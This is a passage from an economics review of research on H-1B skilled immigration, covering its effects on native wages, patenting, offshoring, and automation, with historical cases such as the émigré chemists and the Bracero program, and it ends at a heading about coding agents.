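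Abramitzky and colleagues measured how much of each industry's output depends, directly or through other suppliers, on the industries that received visas. They excluded computer systems design from the comparison to capture only its effects on other industries. Incomes rose in industries that buy from visa-using industries. Workers in insurance, which is fairly dependent on visa-using industries, gained 1.0 percent in 2001–2009 and 1.6 percent in 2010–2019 relative to workers in child day care, which is less dependent on them. Incomes showed no detectable change in industries that sell to visa-using industries. The estimated gain in customer industries is positive in every version of the analysis, though not statistically significant in some of the stricter ones.

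The test depends heavily on the fixed-share assumption. If customers spend more in total when software gets cheaper, the contractor grows and its suppliers gain even from a pure rise in productivity. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that two opposite effects on suppliers could cancel out. *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the United States* (Bound, Khanna and Morales, 2018) provides some independent support for the assumption. It estimated how purchases of information technology (IT) respond to price. The result was statistically indistinguishable from a one percent rise in quantity for each one percent price cut, which would keep total spending constant, as the test requires.

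The internet, faster chips and better programming tools also made the software industry more productive after 2000. They would have helped the industry's customers and had little effect on its suppliers, just as the visas would. The supplier test is therefore decent evidence that the industry's gains came from productivity, but weaker evidence that the visas caused them.

### Cities that drew foreign engineers

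*Foreign STEM Workers and Native Wages and Employment in U.S. Cities* (Peri, Shih and Sparber, 2014) compares 219 cities between 1990 and 2010. Foreign engineers might choose cities where pay is already rising, which would distort a simple comparison of places with more and fewer of them. The paper therefore predicts how many foreign STEM workers each city would receive, using their distribution across cities in 1980 and later national changes in H-1B numbers. These predictions shouldn't depend on how well a city's employers are doing at the time.

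*Wage and Employment Effects of Foreign STEM Workers* (NBER, 2014) found a very large effect on wages. In cities where growth in foreign STEM workers was higher by one percentage point of total employment, native graduates' wages grew by 7 to 8 percentage points more. Other groups' employment didn't change. In the version published in 2015, Peri and co-authors also reported smaller wage gains for natives without degrees.

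Rough arithmetic suggests that this estimate is too large. In a city with a million workers, one percentage point of employment is 10,000 foreign engineers. If 300,000 of the workers are native graduates earning $80,000 each, a 7.5 percent raise for them comes to $1.8 billion a year, or $180,000 for each engineer who arrived. Spillovers from talented people can be large, but $180,000 each would be extraordinary and is probably more than the engineer earns. Applying the industry study's 1.16 percent to the same graduates gives about $28,000 per engineer, or twice that after allowing for the unissued visas.

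The boom probably explains part of the difference. Bound and colleagues note that employers largely decide where H-1B workers live, and that the boom may have been strongest in places that already had many technology firms, such as Silicon Valley. The 1980 map would then predict both which cities would receive immigrants and which were about to boom. National H-1B numbers don't solve the problem either, because they followed the boom and bust more closely than they followed the legal cap. Peri, Shih and Sparber later tried to use the 2007 and 2008 lotteries, in which employers in some cities happened to win more often than those in others, but this varied too little between cities to give a reliable answer.

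Comparing cities leaves out gains that reach every city alike, but it includes benefits that comparing industries misses, such as a local bank learning from a nearby software firm. Those benefits don't seem large enough to explain why the city estimate is six times the industry estimate. Some of the wage gain also went to housing, since NBER reports that housing costs rose for college-educated residents.

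### When the cap fell in 2004

If foreign engineers take jobs that natives would otherwise hold, cutting the number of visas should bring those jobs back. Anna Maria Mayda, Francesc Ortega, Giovanni Peri, Kevin Shih and Chad Sparber studied the H-1B cap's return to 65,000 by comparing firms subject to the cap with exempt employers, such as universities, from fiscal 2002 to 2009.

Firms subject to the H-1B cap hired fewer H-1B workers and didn't hire more natives to replace them, according to research summarized in Feedbagel's *Study Finds H-1B Visa Reductions Did Not Boost Native Employment*. The research also found that the remaining visas went more heavily to Indian workers in computer jobs. This shift matters for interpreting the wage studies because a lower cap doesn't reduce every kind of skilled immigration in proportion, and native programmers may get less relief from competition than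 the size of the cut suggests.

Employers had left most of the 2003 visas unused, so the cut had little effect at first and became severe only as demand recovered. It also kept out few workers compared with the millions of native graduates in the same occupations. A modest gain for native programmers could therefore have gone undetected, so the finding is stronger evidence against a large one-for-one replacement than against any replacement at all.

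Bound and colleagues describe another study of the same visa cut, in which Ghosh, Mayda and Ortega (2014) followed publicly traded companies from 2001 to 2006. Productivity, size and profit fell more at the companies that relied most on H-1B workers than at the others. The boom complicates this result too, because companies that relied on H-1B workers in 2001 were often technology companies, and many of them would have done worse than the rest of the market even without the cut.

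### An economy with fewer computer scientists

Bound and colleagues built a model of the US economy from 1994 to 2001 and adjusted it until it reproduced the main trends in pay, prices and employment. They then reran it with the number of foreign computer scientists frozen at the 1994 level. Both versions include the same technology boom, so the difference between them is the model's estimate of the effect of immigration.

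The model divides the economy into an IT industry and everything else. Both sectors hire computer scientists, other graduates and people without degrees. The model assumes that foreign and native computer scientists do the same work for the same pay, though whether H-1B workers really earn the same as natives is disputed. Clemens (2026), in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*, argues that a widely used estimate of the gap is badly biased. Native students choose a major based on future pay, and graduates can change occupation at a cost that rises with age. When the IT industry employs one percent more computer scientists, the productivity of every IT firm rises by 0.23 percent because computer scientists' inventions spread.

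The ranges in the next table come from varying how easily firms can replace computer scientists with other graduates. Each figure compares the actual 2001 economy with the frozen one.

| Outcome in 2001 | Effect of the extra foreign computer scientists |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists' pay | −2.6% to −5.1% |
| Natives working in computer science | −6.1% to −10.8% |
| Other graduates' pay | +0.04% to +0.28% |
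| Pay of workers without a degree | +0.43% to +0.52% |
| Relative price of IT goods | −1.9% to −2.4% |
| IT industry profits | +0.6% to +0.7% |

For every 100 foreign computer scientists who came, between 33 and 61 natives worked in other graduate occupations instead of computer science. Most of them were not unemployed in the model, and being able to change occupation limited their losses. When the researchers didn't let natives change occupation, computer scientists' pay fell by 7.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent.

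US workers as a whole gained between $8.2 billion and $10.9 billion a year in 1999 dollars, or 0.2 to 0.3 percent of their income. Most of the gain went to people without degrees, who don't compete with computer scientists for jobs and who benefit from cheaper technology. Native graduates as a group lost a little, because computer scientists lost more than other graduates gained.

The assumptions in Bound and colleagues' model produce much of its estimated effects. Pay falls for native computer scientists because the model treats foreign ones as identical, so the simulation can be used to estimate how large the loss might be but not to test whether it happened. The gain for everyone else depends mostly on an assumed spillover, in which IT firms become 0.23 percent more productive for each 1 percent rise in total employment of computer scientists. That employment rose by about 8 percent in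 the middle version of the model, making IT firms about 1.8 percent more productive, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in the price of IT goods. When Bound and colleagues removed the spillover, the gain for US workers dropped from 0.21 percent to 0.03 percent, and graduates outside computer science went from a small gain to a small loss.

The researchers got the 0.23 estimate by crediting computer scientists with all of the IT industry's productivity growth that the trend lines didn't explain, and they say this probably overstates the gain. The true gain is therefore likely between 0.23 and the lower estimate. Much of the case for skilled immigration rests on how much another technical worker adds to everyone else's output, and AI could raise or lower that amount.

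Newer models relax some of the assumptions of the 2018 model, which doesn't include US firms moving work abroad. Khanna and Morales (2025), in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, added India, where the chance of an American job led more people to study computing. They found that migration raised the average worker's welfare in both countries, though some groups lost, and that it helped shift IT production from the United States to India. Hegarty and Mehra (2026), in *Worker Selection and Skilled Immigration Policy*, question whether foreign and native workers are interchangeable. They found that foreign-born workers in occupations with many H-1B holders earn more on average, which suggests employers are bringing in unusually productive people. If so, each visa holder contributes more than the 2018 model assumes, and may also be a tougher competitor.

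### How large the losses and gains are

In Bound and colleagues' simulation, the extra foreign computer scientists amounted to about a quarter of one percent of the US workforce in 2001. Multiplying the model's middle estimates by four therefore gives the approximate effect of one percent more workers, which can be compared with the industry and city results.

| Change in natives' pay for one percent more workers | Closest competitors | Other graduates | No degree |
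|---|---|---|---|
| Industries (Abramitzky and colleagues) | −0.1% | +1.2% | +0.8%, very uncertain |
| Cities (Peri and colleagues) | Included with other graduates | +7% to +8% | Smaller gain |
| Simulation (Bound and colleagues) | −14% | +0.4% | +1.8% |

In the industry study, the closest competitors are all native graduates in STEM jobs, while in the simulation they are computer scientists. The industry figures count authorized visas, so the effect per actual arrival would be about double.

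The table shows gains for complements in all three rows and losses for close competitors in both rows that separate them out. The 2007 lottery study fits this pattern. At winning firms, pay fell for native graduates who had been there a few years and rose for most of their coworkers. The industry figures look the most usable of the gains, because the boom probably inflated the city figure and the simulated gains depend on the spillover.

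The losses are harder to pin down because the estimates, −0.1 and −14 percent, are so far apart. This is partly because the simulation puts all the newcomers into one small occupation, whereas the industry study averages over engineers and scientists of every kind. But the industry study would also miss much of any loss to programmers, because they can move between industries. If extra visas push down programmers' pay at a software contractor, pay at a bank should fall too, since the bank's programmers could take jobs at the contractor. Comparing the two industries would then show almost no difference, even if programmers everywhere were earning less. Abramitzky and colleagues identify the same problem in the city studies.

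The lottery can't reveal a nationwide fall in programmers' pay either, because it compares firms that hire from the same pool. The simulation covers the whole market but assumes newcomers are perfect substitutes for natives. The loss to native programmers is therefore probably larger than the industry study's 0.1 percent per point and smaller than the simulation's 14, and none of these studies narrows that range much further.

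## Effects on invention

Economists usually measure invention by counting patents. US patents list the inventors' home cities and usually the company that owns the patent, so researchers can count patents by place, firm or industry. Studies of skilled immigration that use these counts have found conflicting results. Cities and states that took in more skilled immigrants produced more patents, and immigrants who invent are unusually productive. But firms that won extra H-1B visas didn't patent more, and neither did the industries that hired most of the H-1B workers.

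### Cities and states that took in more immigrants

In *The Supply Side of Innovation*, Kerr and Lincoln (2010) tested whether patenting rose more in cities that relied heavily on H-1B workers when the national number of those workers grew. They studied 281 US cities from 1995 to 2008, a period when Congress tripled the visa cap and then let it fall back. Because patents don't record where inventors were born, Kerr and Lincoln inferred ethnicity from names using two commercial databases built for marketing, which classify Gupta as Indian and Chang as Chinese, for example. They used inventors with Anglo-Saxon names, who account for about 70 percent of domestic patents, as a proxy for natives.

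Kerr and Lincoln found that when the number of H-1B workers in the country grew by 10 percent, Indian and Chinese invention grew by 1 to 4 percent more in a city whose reliance on the visa was one standard deviation higher. Total invention grew by 0.3 to 0.7 percent more, mostly because of the newcomers' own patents. Indian and Chinese inventors produced about 15 percent of domestic patents by 2004, so a rise of 1 to 4 percent in their patenting alone adds 0.15 to 0.6 percent to the total. Natives patented about as much as before, or perhaps slightly more, and the study could rule out that immigrants crowded them out. The response was stronger among 77 listed companies that produce about a quarter of US patents, especially computer firms such as Microsoft and Oracle.

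The split by inventors' names is the most convincing evidence. A local technology boom might have brought in visa holders and raised patenting at the same time, but it should also have raised patenting by people with Anglo-Saxon names. The pattern didn't appear in Canadian cities, and it held when Kerr and Lincoln left out computer patents.

The rise in total invention is less certain, because it is small and a boom could have produced it. Doran and colleagues ran a related test on the 2004 drop in the visa cap, using tax and patent records for firms across the country. Visas seemed to raise patenting, but the effect disappeared when the researchers allowed firms that started with more patents to follow a different trend. They caution that this result may not apply to other studies.

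Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle (2010), in *How Much Does Immigration Boost Innovation?*, found a much larger effect by comparing states between 1940 and 2000. When immigrant graduates' share of a state's population rose by one percentage point, patents per person rose by 9 to 18 percent. They predicted each state's inflow from where immigrants of different origins had lived in 1940, much as the city wage study did with the 1980 pattern.

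A change of one percentage point in today's US population is about 3.4 million people, or forty years of capped H-1B visas. On these figures, one year's 85,000 visas would raise patents per person by between 0.2 and 0.45 percent, if H-1B workers invent as much as immigrant graduates in general.

Immigrants' own patents explain part of the effect. In a 2003 survey, immigrant graduates patented at twice the native rate because far more of them had degrees in science and engineering. In a working-paper version of the study, Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle calculated that this alone implies about 6 percent more patents per capita for each percentage-point rise in immigrant graduates' share of the population. Any effect beyond 6 percent must come from immigrants leading other people to invent more, or from a flaw in the comparison. Kerr and Lincoln found almost no spillover to natives within a few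 years. Spillovers might take decades to build up, in which case only the state study would capture them. But states that already drew immigrants in 1940 may also have had universities and industries that would have raised their patenting anyway.

### Immigrant inventors and their collaborators

*The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues, 2023) linked patents to address records that include part of most people's Social Security numbers. It classified inventors as immigrants if they first received a number at age 20 or later.

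Immigrants made up 16 percent of US inventors from 1990 to 2016 and produced 23 percent of patents, so the average immigrant inventor produced over 50 percent more patents than the average native one. Their patents were of at least equal quality. Immigrants' share is 24 percent when patents are weighted by later citations and 25 percent when they are weighted by the stock market's reaction to the grant. The gap in output emerges in inventors' most productive years, their late thirties and early forties. About 30 percent of it exists because immigrants more often live in highly inventive counties and work in active fields.

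Bernstein and colleagues then looked for an effect on the people immigrants work with. They studied inventors who died before the age of 60, comparing everyone who had shared a patent with them to similar inventors who hadn't lost a colleague. The co-inventors' output fell by about 9 percent after a native inventor's death and about 17 percent after an immigrant's, and these declines were gradual and lasting. The difference grew when the researchers adjusted for everything they could observe about the inventors. They attribute it to an immigrant "secret sauce" that they can't explain.

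Bernstein and colleagues attribute 36 percent of US innovation since 1990 to immigrants. This is 13 points more than immigrants' own share of patents because it includes their effect on collaborators, which the study estimates from what happens after an inventor dies. The figure isn't the share of innovation that would have been lost without immigration, since other people would have taken some of the same jobs. A death also breaks up a team that worked well, while a firm that never hires a particular engineer can build a different team from the start. Bernstein and colleagues say they can't estimate how a change in the total number of immigrant inventors would affect natives.

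The study also covers only people who have patented an invention. Most skilled workers never patent anything, so the productivity of immigrant inventors is weak evidence of how much an additional H-1B recipient would invent.

### Firms that won the lottery

The visa lotteries give the best evidence on the effect of admitting one more worker, and Doran and colleagues found no gain in patents. They counted the patents that each firm in the 2005 and 2006 draws applied for up to eight years afterwards. Among firms with ten or fewer employees, one extra win raised patenting by an estimated 0.03 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −0.42 to +0.47 percent. The result was similar when they weighted patents by citations, and when they looked only at the draws for people with US master's degrees, who might be expected to invent more. Winning firms also didn't claim more of the federal tax credit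 for research spending, though those estimates are less precise.

Large and unusually inventive companies file most patents, but these two draws include too few of them for a precise estimate. For companies that had patented before, Doran and colleagues therefore relied on the 2007 draw, which has rougher records, and on changes in the cap. They found no increase in patents there either. Kerr and Lincoln's study of 77 listed companies suggests an increase, but its clearest results are for Indian and Chinese inventors, whose patents can increase without raising a company's total.

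The result fits the same researchers' finding on employment. If a firm hires another engineer when it loses the visa lottery, winning increases its patents only if the visa holder is more inventive than that engineer. Doran and colleagues conclude that the two are about equally inventive. They also point out that the displaced engineer may invent elsewhere, in which case national patenting could rise even though patenting at the winning firms did not. That would reconcile their result with Kerr and Lincoln's, but they couldn't test this possibility.

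They also argue that most H-1B workers aren't in inventive jobs. Most applications list "systems analysis and programming", and the salaries on those forms are closest to the average pay of computer support specialists, technicians and systems administrators, well below what software engineers earned in the same states. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the applicants were about 30 on average, while the benchmark includes people with decades of experience. The pay data still suggest that the typical visa did not go to a senior researcher.

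### Where the extra patents came from

Abramitzky and colleagues used their method of comparing industries to study patents by listed companies in 79 industries. Industries that later received many visas had already increased their patenting faster than others throughout the 1990s. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that the difference after 2000 was about zero or slightly negative for both patents and citations.

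They then asked why regional studies had found a gain. They split the states into those that used H-1B workers more than the median and those that used them less, and compared how fast patenting grew in each group after 1999. The table converts their results into ratios, so 1.75 means that by 2019 patents had grown 75 percent more in the high-visa states than in the low-visa states.

| Industries filing the patents | High-visa states relative to low-visa states, 2019 (1999 = 1) |
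|---|---|
| All industries | 1.75 |
| Computer systems design | 1.34 |
| Others with more than one extra visa worker per hundred | 1.49 |
| Industries below that level | 2.10 |

The high-visa states pulled ahead in patenting, but mostly in industries that hired few H-1B workers. Abramitzky and colleagues conclude that the visas are unlikely to have directly caused the extra patents. They also tested whether industries with few visa workers had benefited by buying from industries that used the visas, and found no clear link.

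This weakens the regional evidence but doesn't overturn it. The exposure measure divides the number of visa workers by an industry's whole workforce, but a small number of laboratory staff produce most of its patents. A drug company with 10,000 employees could hire 80 foreign chemists and still fall below the threshold of one per hundred. The patent records also omit private companies, which include most startups. State totals can't show who the inventors were, whereas Kerr and Lincoln found that the extra patents in visa-reliant cities came mostly from inventors with Indian and Chinese names.

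The H-1B program probably raised patenting somewhat, through patents that visa holders filed themselves, and did little to make natives patent more. The evidence for the increase comes from one research design that the boom may have distorted, so the effect may be close to zero.

### What patents miss in software

Patents suit some industries much better than others. In surveys from the late twentieth century, inventors considered patents the most effective way to protect an invention only in chemicals and pharmaceuticals. Software firms constantly improve their products without patenting the changes. Patent counts therefore miss new and valuable work, such as an engineer halving the time a hospital's billing system takes to run.

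Abramitzky and colleagues explain how the industries that received visas could raise the incomes of their non-technical staff and customers without filing more patents. They argue that for people whose job is to improve a product, doing the work better and inventing are often the same activity. They also note that the H-1B program selects workers for their ability to do a specialized job, which is different from a talent for patentable invention.

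The economists Gaurav Khanna and Munseob Lee looked instead at product turnover, the rate at which firms introduce new products and drop old ones. Abramitzky and colleagues cite this work as evidence that much of the innovation connected with H-1B workers is never patented. The startup lottery results are consistent with this, since the investors who favored the winners presumably saw some progress worth paying for.

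Unpatented improvement is also a convenient explanation, because it fits any finding of no extra patents. The income gains support it, but the previous section showed that the dot-com boom may account for some of those gains. The safest conclusion is that H-1B workers in software have not caused a measurable rise in patented invention, but may well have improved products in ways that nobody has measured directly.

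### Chemists who fled Germany

H-1B workers are mostly ordinary professional hires, so economists have used historical cases to study how exceptional scientists affect the countries that take them in.

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered civil servants of "non-Aryan" descent, including university professors, to retire. German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 of their 535 chemists, and 26 of the 93 later worked in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, studied 166 fields of technology in which German and Austrian chemists had taken out US patents. The émigrés had patented in 60 of them. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in these 60 fields relative to the other 106.

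Because the émigrés might have moved into fields that were already about to grow in America, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 to predict where the émigrés would be active. The Nazis' reasons for the dismissals had nothing to do with the prospects of American chemistry. This method raised the estimate to 71 percent. Moser and colleagues think the first estimate was too low because British universities had taken many of the most prominent refugees, and because antisemitism in America kept others out of the best fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for instance, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

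Both figures are surprisingly large for 26 people. American inventors produced about 1.37 million patents in the 166 fields between 1920 and 1970. If the émigrés' fields had an average share of these, a 31 percent increase would mean roughly 85,000 extra patents after 1933, or more than 3,000 per émigré professor. Some patents count in several fields, which inflates the total, but not by enough for 26 people and their students to plausibly account for it. Moser and colleagues point out that younger German chemists who were not yet professors were active in the same fields. The estimates probably reflect the work of this larger wave of refugees. They may also include some growth that would have happened anyway, since the effect shrank most when the researchers accounted for each field's earlier trend.

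The way the émigrés affected invention is clearer than the size of their effect. Their own patents never totaled much more than ten a year. Patenting increased because new people entered the émigrés' fields, not because American inventors already there became more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 fields before. Americans who had shared a patent with an émigré became much more active in the émigrés' fields after 1940 and remained so through the 1950s. These Americans' other co-inventors also patented more. The émigrés seem to have acted as teachers, bringing their subjects to people who would otherwise have done something else. The increase took years to appear, so a study that stopped in 1940 would have missed much of it.

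### Soviet mathematicians

When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. In a 2012 study, George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared the fields of mathematics in which the newcomers were active with other fields. According to Moser and colleagues, the study found that American mathematicians already working in the newcomers' fields published less after the Soviet mathematicians arrived. Abramitzky and colleagues add that the newcomers crowded Americans out of top positions.

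The likely reason is that universities had a limited number of mathematics posts, and journals had a limited number of pages, at least for some years. When a university hired a Soviet mathematician, an American went without the job. Chemists with new ideas didn't face the same limit, because chemical companies could hire more researchers if the work was profitable, and the patent office could grant any number of patents.

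The two studies agree more than they seem to. In both, established Americans in the field didn't benefit from the newcomers, and in mathematics they lost. The chemistry study found its gain among new entrants, whom Borjas and Doran didn't focus on. If the Soviet arrivals taught graduate students who later did better work as a result, a study of established mathematicians would miss it. The mathematics results are also better evidence of who did the work than of how much good mathematics appeared in total. If the newcomers published better papers in the same limited journal pages, the subject could have advanced faster while American careers suffered.

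### Capable practitioners and exceptional researchers

These studies measure the effects of admitting different groups of immigrants. Most capped H-1B places go to people who can do a specialized job well. Admitting more of them seems to raise the incomes of their non-technical coworkers and their industries' customers, and to help some startups raise money. It adds few patents, and probably few or none at the firms that hire them. There is a fair case for more of these visas, but it rests on getting more and better software written rather than on more patents.

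Exceptional researchers can have an effect far beyond their own output, because other people take up their ideas and join their fields. The émigré chemists are the clearest example, and evidence from the deaths of immigrant inventors suggests a similar effect among ordinary co-inventors. The evidence here is thinner, however, because it rests on a few episodes, one of them with implausibly large numbers, and on observational comparisons of people who were already successful. Researchers can't use a visa lottery to settle the question, because O-1 visas and university H-1B hires aren't capped.

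Visa categories also don't separate the two groups. Jennifer Hunt's research, cited by Bernstein and colleagues, found that the most innovative immigrants come on student and temporary work visas, which also bring in large numbers of ordinary programmers. Kerr and Lincoln add that these immigrants patent more than natives mostly because of their higher education and fields of study. In a draft of their state study, Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle likewise found larger gains from immigrants with postgraduate degrees, and from scientists and engineers, than from immigrant graduates in general. A country could therefore get more invention from the same number of visas by favoring advanced degrees in science, although a degree only roughly predicts who will be exceptional.

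Even with perfect selection, admitting exceptional researchers will add more invention if laboratories and universities can expand to employ them and the colleagues who follow. An outstanding researcher who takes the last post in a department with a fixed budget replaces someone else, so the gain is the difference between the two. In a field that is hiring, the same researcher can bring in new people, as the chemists did.

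## Offshoring and automation when visas are refused

If the government refuses the visa for the fifth developer at the software company in the first section, the company can hire someone already in the country, do without, give the job to someone abroad, or automate the work. Firms didn't hire more natives after the cap fell in 2004, although supporters of tighter limits usually expect companies to hire locally. Some small firms that lost the 2007 lottery closed or turned to TN visas. Studies of a company's US staff miss offshoring and automation, so economists have looked for them in other records.

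### Jobs that move abroad

Glennon (2019), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, linked visa records to confidential government surveys that list how many people each of 2,263 US multinationals employs in each foreign country. The first test uses the 2004 cut in the visa cap to compare companies that had filed many visa applications per US employee in 2001, when the cap wasn't limiting anyone, with companies that had filed none.

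Foreign employment grew slowly, at about the same rate in both groups, until 2004. After the cut, it rose 27 percent more at the heavy users, and the gap widened as visas became scarcer. Research staff abroad increased too, so the growth wasn't only in factories or sales offices. Companies that used the visa little or moderately showed no clear response. The heavy users had filed at least 16 applications per 1,000 US employees, and on Glennon's figures there were only about 60 of them. The 27 percent therefore applies only to a few companies that depended on the visa, and an ordinary manufacturer with a few foreign engineers probably changed little.

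Foreign employment grew most in India, China and Canada, though it also rose in other countries. Most of the workers come from India and China. Fortune (2025) reports that Indians received 71 percent of H-1B approvals in 2024 and Chinese workers 12 percent. Canada is close to US headquarters and admits skilled workers more freely, so a company can bring an Indian engineer to Vancouver when it can't bring the same person to Seattle.

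The second test uses the 2007 and 2008 lotteries. Glennon's 2020 version estimates that companies hired 0.4 people abroad for each visa refused, and that the most globalized companies hired 0.9. This evidence isolates the effect of losing the lottery less well than the studies of US staff do. Glennon counts refusals as early applications minus visas received, and divides them by the company's US workforce. This measure is high for a company that wants many visas for its size, even if it had average luck, so the estimate mixes the effect of losing with the effect of depending on the visa. The count also includes forms that never became petitions, and overcounting refusals would make the estimated number of jobs abroad per refusal too small.

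Even so, both tests point the same way. Admitting fewer immigrants might have reduced offshoring, because immigrant employees can help a company open offices in their home countries. Glennon's results imply that the opposite effect was stronger.

The 0.4 figure shouldn't be applied to the whole H-1B program. The data leave out companies with no foreign offices, which would find it harder to move a job, and the Indian outsourcing companies that file the most applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* also notes that the policy changes happened nearly two decades ago. Companies have since learned to run teams remotely, so a multinational might move more jobs per refusal today.

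### Workers who go to Canada

In 2017 the US government tightened the test for an H-1B without changing the cap. For some occupations, a bachelor's degree was no longer enough to show that a job was a specialty occupation. Brinatti and Guo (2026), in *Third-Country Effects of US Immigration Policy*, estimate that by 2018 approvals were 140,000 below their earlier trend. More than half of the denials were for people who already held the visa. By 2019 Canada had admitted 76,000 more skilled immigrants than its trend implied, equal to about 2 percent of workers in its high-skilled services.

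Canada might have admitted more people anyway, so Brinatti and Guo compared groups defined by occupation and country of birth. They counted a group as heavily affected if US denial rates in its occupation were high and its members had previously applied mostly to the United States rather than Canada. They could compare Indian programmers, for example, with Indians in other occupations and with programmers from other countries. Applications to Canada rose most in the most affected groups. In the 2024 version of their paper, they estimate that the US policy raised total applications to Canada in 2018 by about 30 percent.

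Canadian firms that already employed people from the affected groups then grew faster than other firms. Their sales rose, and a larger share came from exports. They also hired more native Canadians, but the average earnings of their native workers fell. Natives may have taken lower pay, or the firms may have hired more junior natives as they expanded.

Brinatti and Guo used these results to build a model of the United States, Canada, India and the rest of the world. An elasticity of substitution between immigrants and natives of 4.3 best fits the Canadian data, the same value that Mahajan and colleagues got from the 2007 lottery. The models differ, since Brinatti and Guo compare immigrants and natives within an occupation, but the match gives some support to the lottery-based value, which rested on a very imprecise estimate.

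In the model, the US restrictions raise the welfare of American computer scientists and lower that of other American workers. Canadian workers gain about 0.2 percent overall. Trade reduces the computer scientists' gains because Canadian companies with more engineers can sell software more cheaply, both to Americans and to foreign customers who would have bought from an American company. Brinatti and Guo calculate that the protected workers' gains would be up to 25 percent larger if the United States didn't trade, so trade removes at most a fifth of the protection. But the model leaves out multinationals that move jobs to their own foreign offices, as the companies Glennon studied did, so it probably underestimates how much of the protection is lost.

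### What farmers did without Mexican workers

The best evidence on automation comes from agriculture. From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero program brought Mexican men to US farms for seasonal work, nearly half a million a year at its peak. Congress let the program end largely because members believed braceros held down American farm wages.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested that belief by comparing states. In the six states most dependent on braceros, including California and Texas, braceros had made up about a third of seasonal farm workers. A standard model predicts that losing this many workers should raise farm wages by about 12 percent if farms can't change their methods, or about 3 percent if they can buy more of the same equipment. Clemens and colleagues reject both predictions. Farm wages in the dependent states rose no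 faster than in states with few braceros, and more slowly than in states with none. The number of American seasonal workers didn't rise either.

Comparing states, like comparing cities or industries, would miss a national rise in wages if workers moved to wherever pay was higher. But few American farm workers changed states in response. Illegal migration doesn't explain the result either, because about 179,000 braceros left Mexico in 1964 and about as many returned, and border arrests barely rose for several years.

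Farmers adjusted by changing how they worked and how much they grew. The table compares output in the states that had relied on braceros with output in other states.

| Crop | Machines in 1964 | Output after braceros left |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Harvesters on sale, few in use | Small, brief fall |
| Cotton | 78% of the main type harvested by machine | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | Thinning and weeding machines on about 40% of farms | Larger, longer fall |
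| Asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers | No comparable machine | Large, lasting fall |

Tomatoes are the clearest case. Harvesters that roughly doubled what each worker could pick had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers bought them. California growers switched to them very quickly after the braceros left. There was no similar jump in adoption in Ohio, where growers had hardly used braceros.

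The model in Clemens and colleagues' study explains why wages stayed flat. Suppose a tomato harvester pays for itself once pickers cost more than $2 an hour. If the braceros leave and the remaining pickers ask for $2.20, growers buy harvesters until they need only as many pickers as they can hire at $2. As long as some farms use machines and others pick by hand, the cost of the machine limits pickers' pay. For crops without a machine, wages can rise further, but only until growers find it cheaper to plant something else or leave the land unplanted.

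### More patents for the crops that lost workers

California's growers only had to adopt harvesters that already existed. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San 2021) examines whether the end of the program also led people to invent new ones. It covers US patents for harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985 and assigns each to a crop by searching its text. Before the program ended, foreign workers' share of seasonal work ranged from 2 percent for tobacco to 55 percent for lettuce.

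After the bracero program ended, a crop's patents rose by 3.3 percent for each additional percentage point of foreign labor in its workforce. The average crop had about four harvesting patents a year before 1965, and a crop whose foreign share was 16 points higher gained roughly three more. Patents rose almost at once, which suggests that some inventions were nearly ready, and stayed high for at least 15 years. Crops that had used few braceros saw almost no change, so inventors don't seem to have simply moved from one crop to another. The increase was largest for harvesting, which used the most labor, and close to zero for soil preparation.

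The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the sample has only 16 crops with a few patents each, and San's other methods give estimates from 1.5 to about 5 percent. A patent also doesn't guarantee a machine that works in the field. Lettuce depended more on foreign workers than any other crop in the sample, but its growers still had no usable harvester when the program ended, so they grew less.

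The farmers lost, as farmland in the counties that had relied most on braceros fell in value relative to other land, and San finds no recovery by 1982. Growers could have bought tomato harvesters in 1963 but mostly preferred to hire braceros, so having to switch made them worse off. Shoppers may have gained later from better machines, but San didn't measure this gain. American farm workers, whom the policy was meant to help, got neither higher pay nor more jobs.

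### When scarcity speeds up invention

Economists have long argued about whether a shortage of workers encourages new technology. John Hicks wrote in 1932 that inventors try to save on whatever has become expensive. But a shortage also means fewer people to use a new tool, which makes it less profitable to develop.

Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, worked out when each effect wins. Let *Y*(*L*, *θ*) be the economy's output, where *L* is the number of workers and *θ* is how advanced its technology is. Companies that develop technology stop improving it when the next improvement would cost as much as it adds to output. Having fewer workers makes further improvement worthwhile if

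∂²*Y* / ∂*L* ∂*θ* < 0

which means that better technology reduces the amount one more worker adds to output. If the expression is positive, a shortage of workers slows technology down instead.

Once a farm has a tomato harvester, an extra picker adds little, so the harvester is worth more when pickers are hard to find. San contrasts this with fertilizer, which increases the crop each worker can bring in, so a farm with fewer workers has less use for it.

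Some software tools help developers work faster, and others do the work in their place. If an editing tool makes each developer 20 percent faster, a company with 100 developers gains the equivalent of 20 more, while a company with 80 gains only 16, so a shortage of developers makes the tool less valuable. A coding agent, an AI system that can write and test a program largely by itself, is worth roughly the salary it saves, so a shortage that raises salaries makes it more valuable. The same product can be either kind of tool, depending on whether a company uses it to help its developers or to avoid hiring them.

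San also points out that automation could slow itself down. If AI replaces many workers, those workers become easier and cheaper to hire, and employers have less reason to automate the next task.

### Would tighter visas speed up coding agents?

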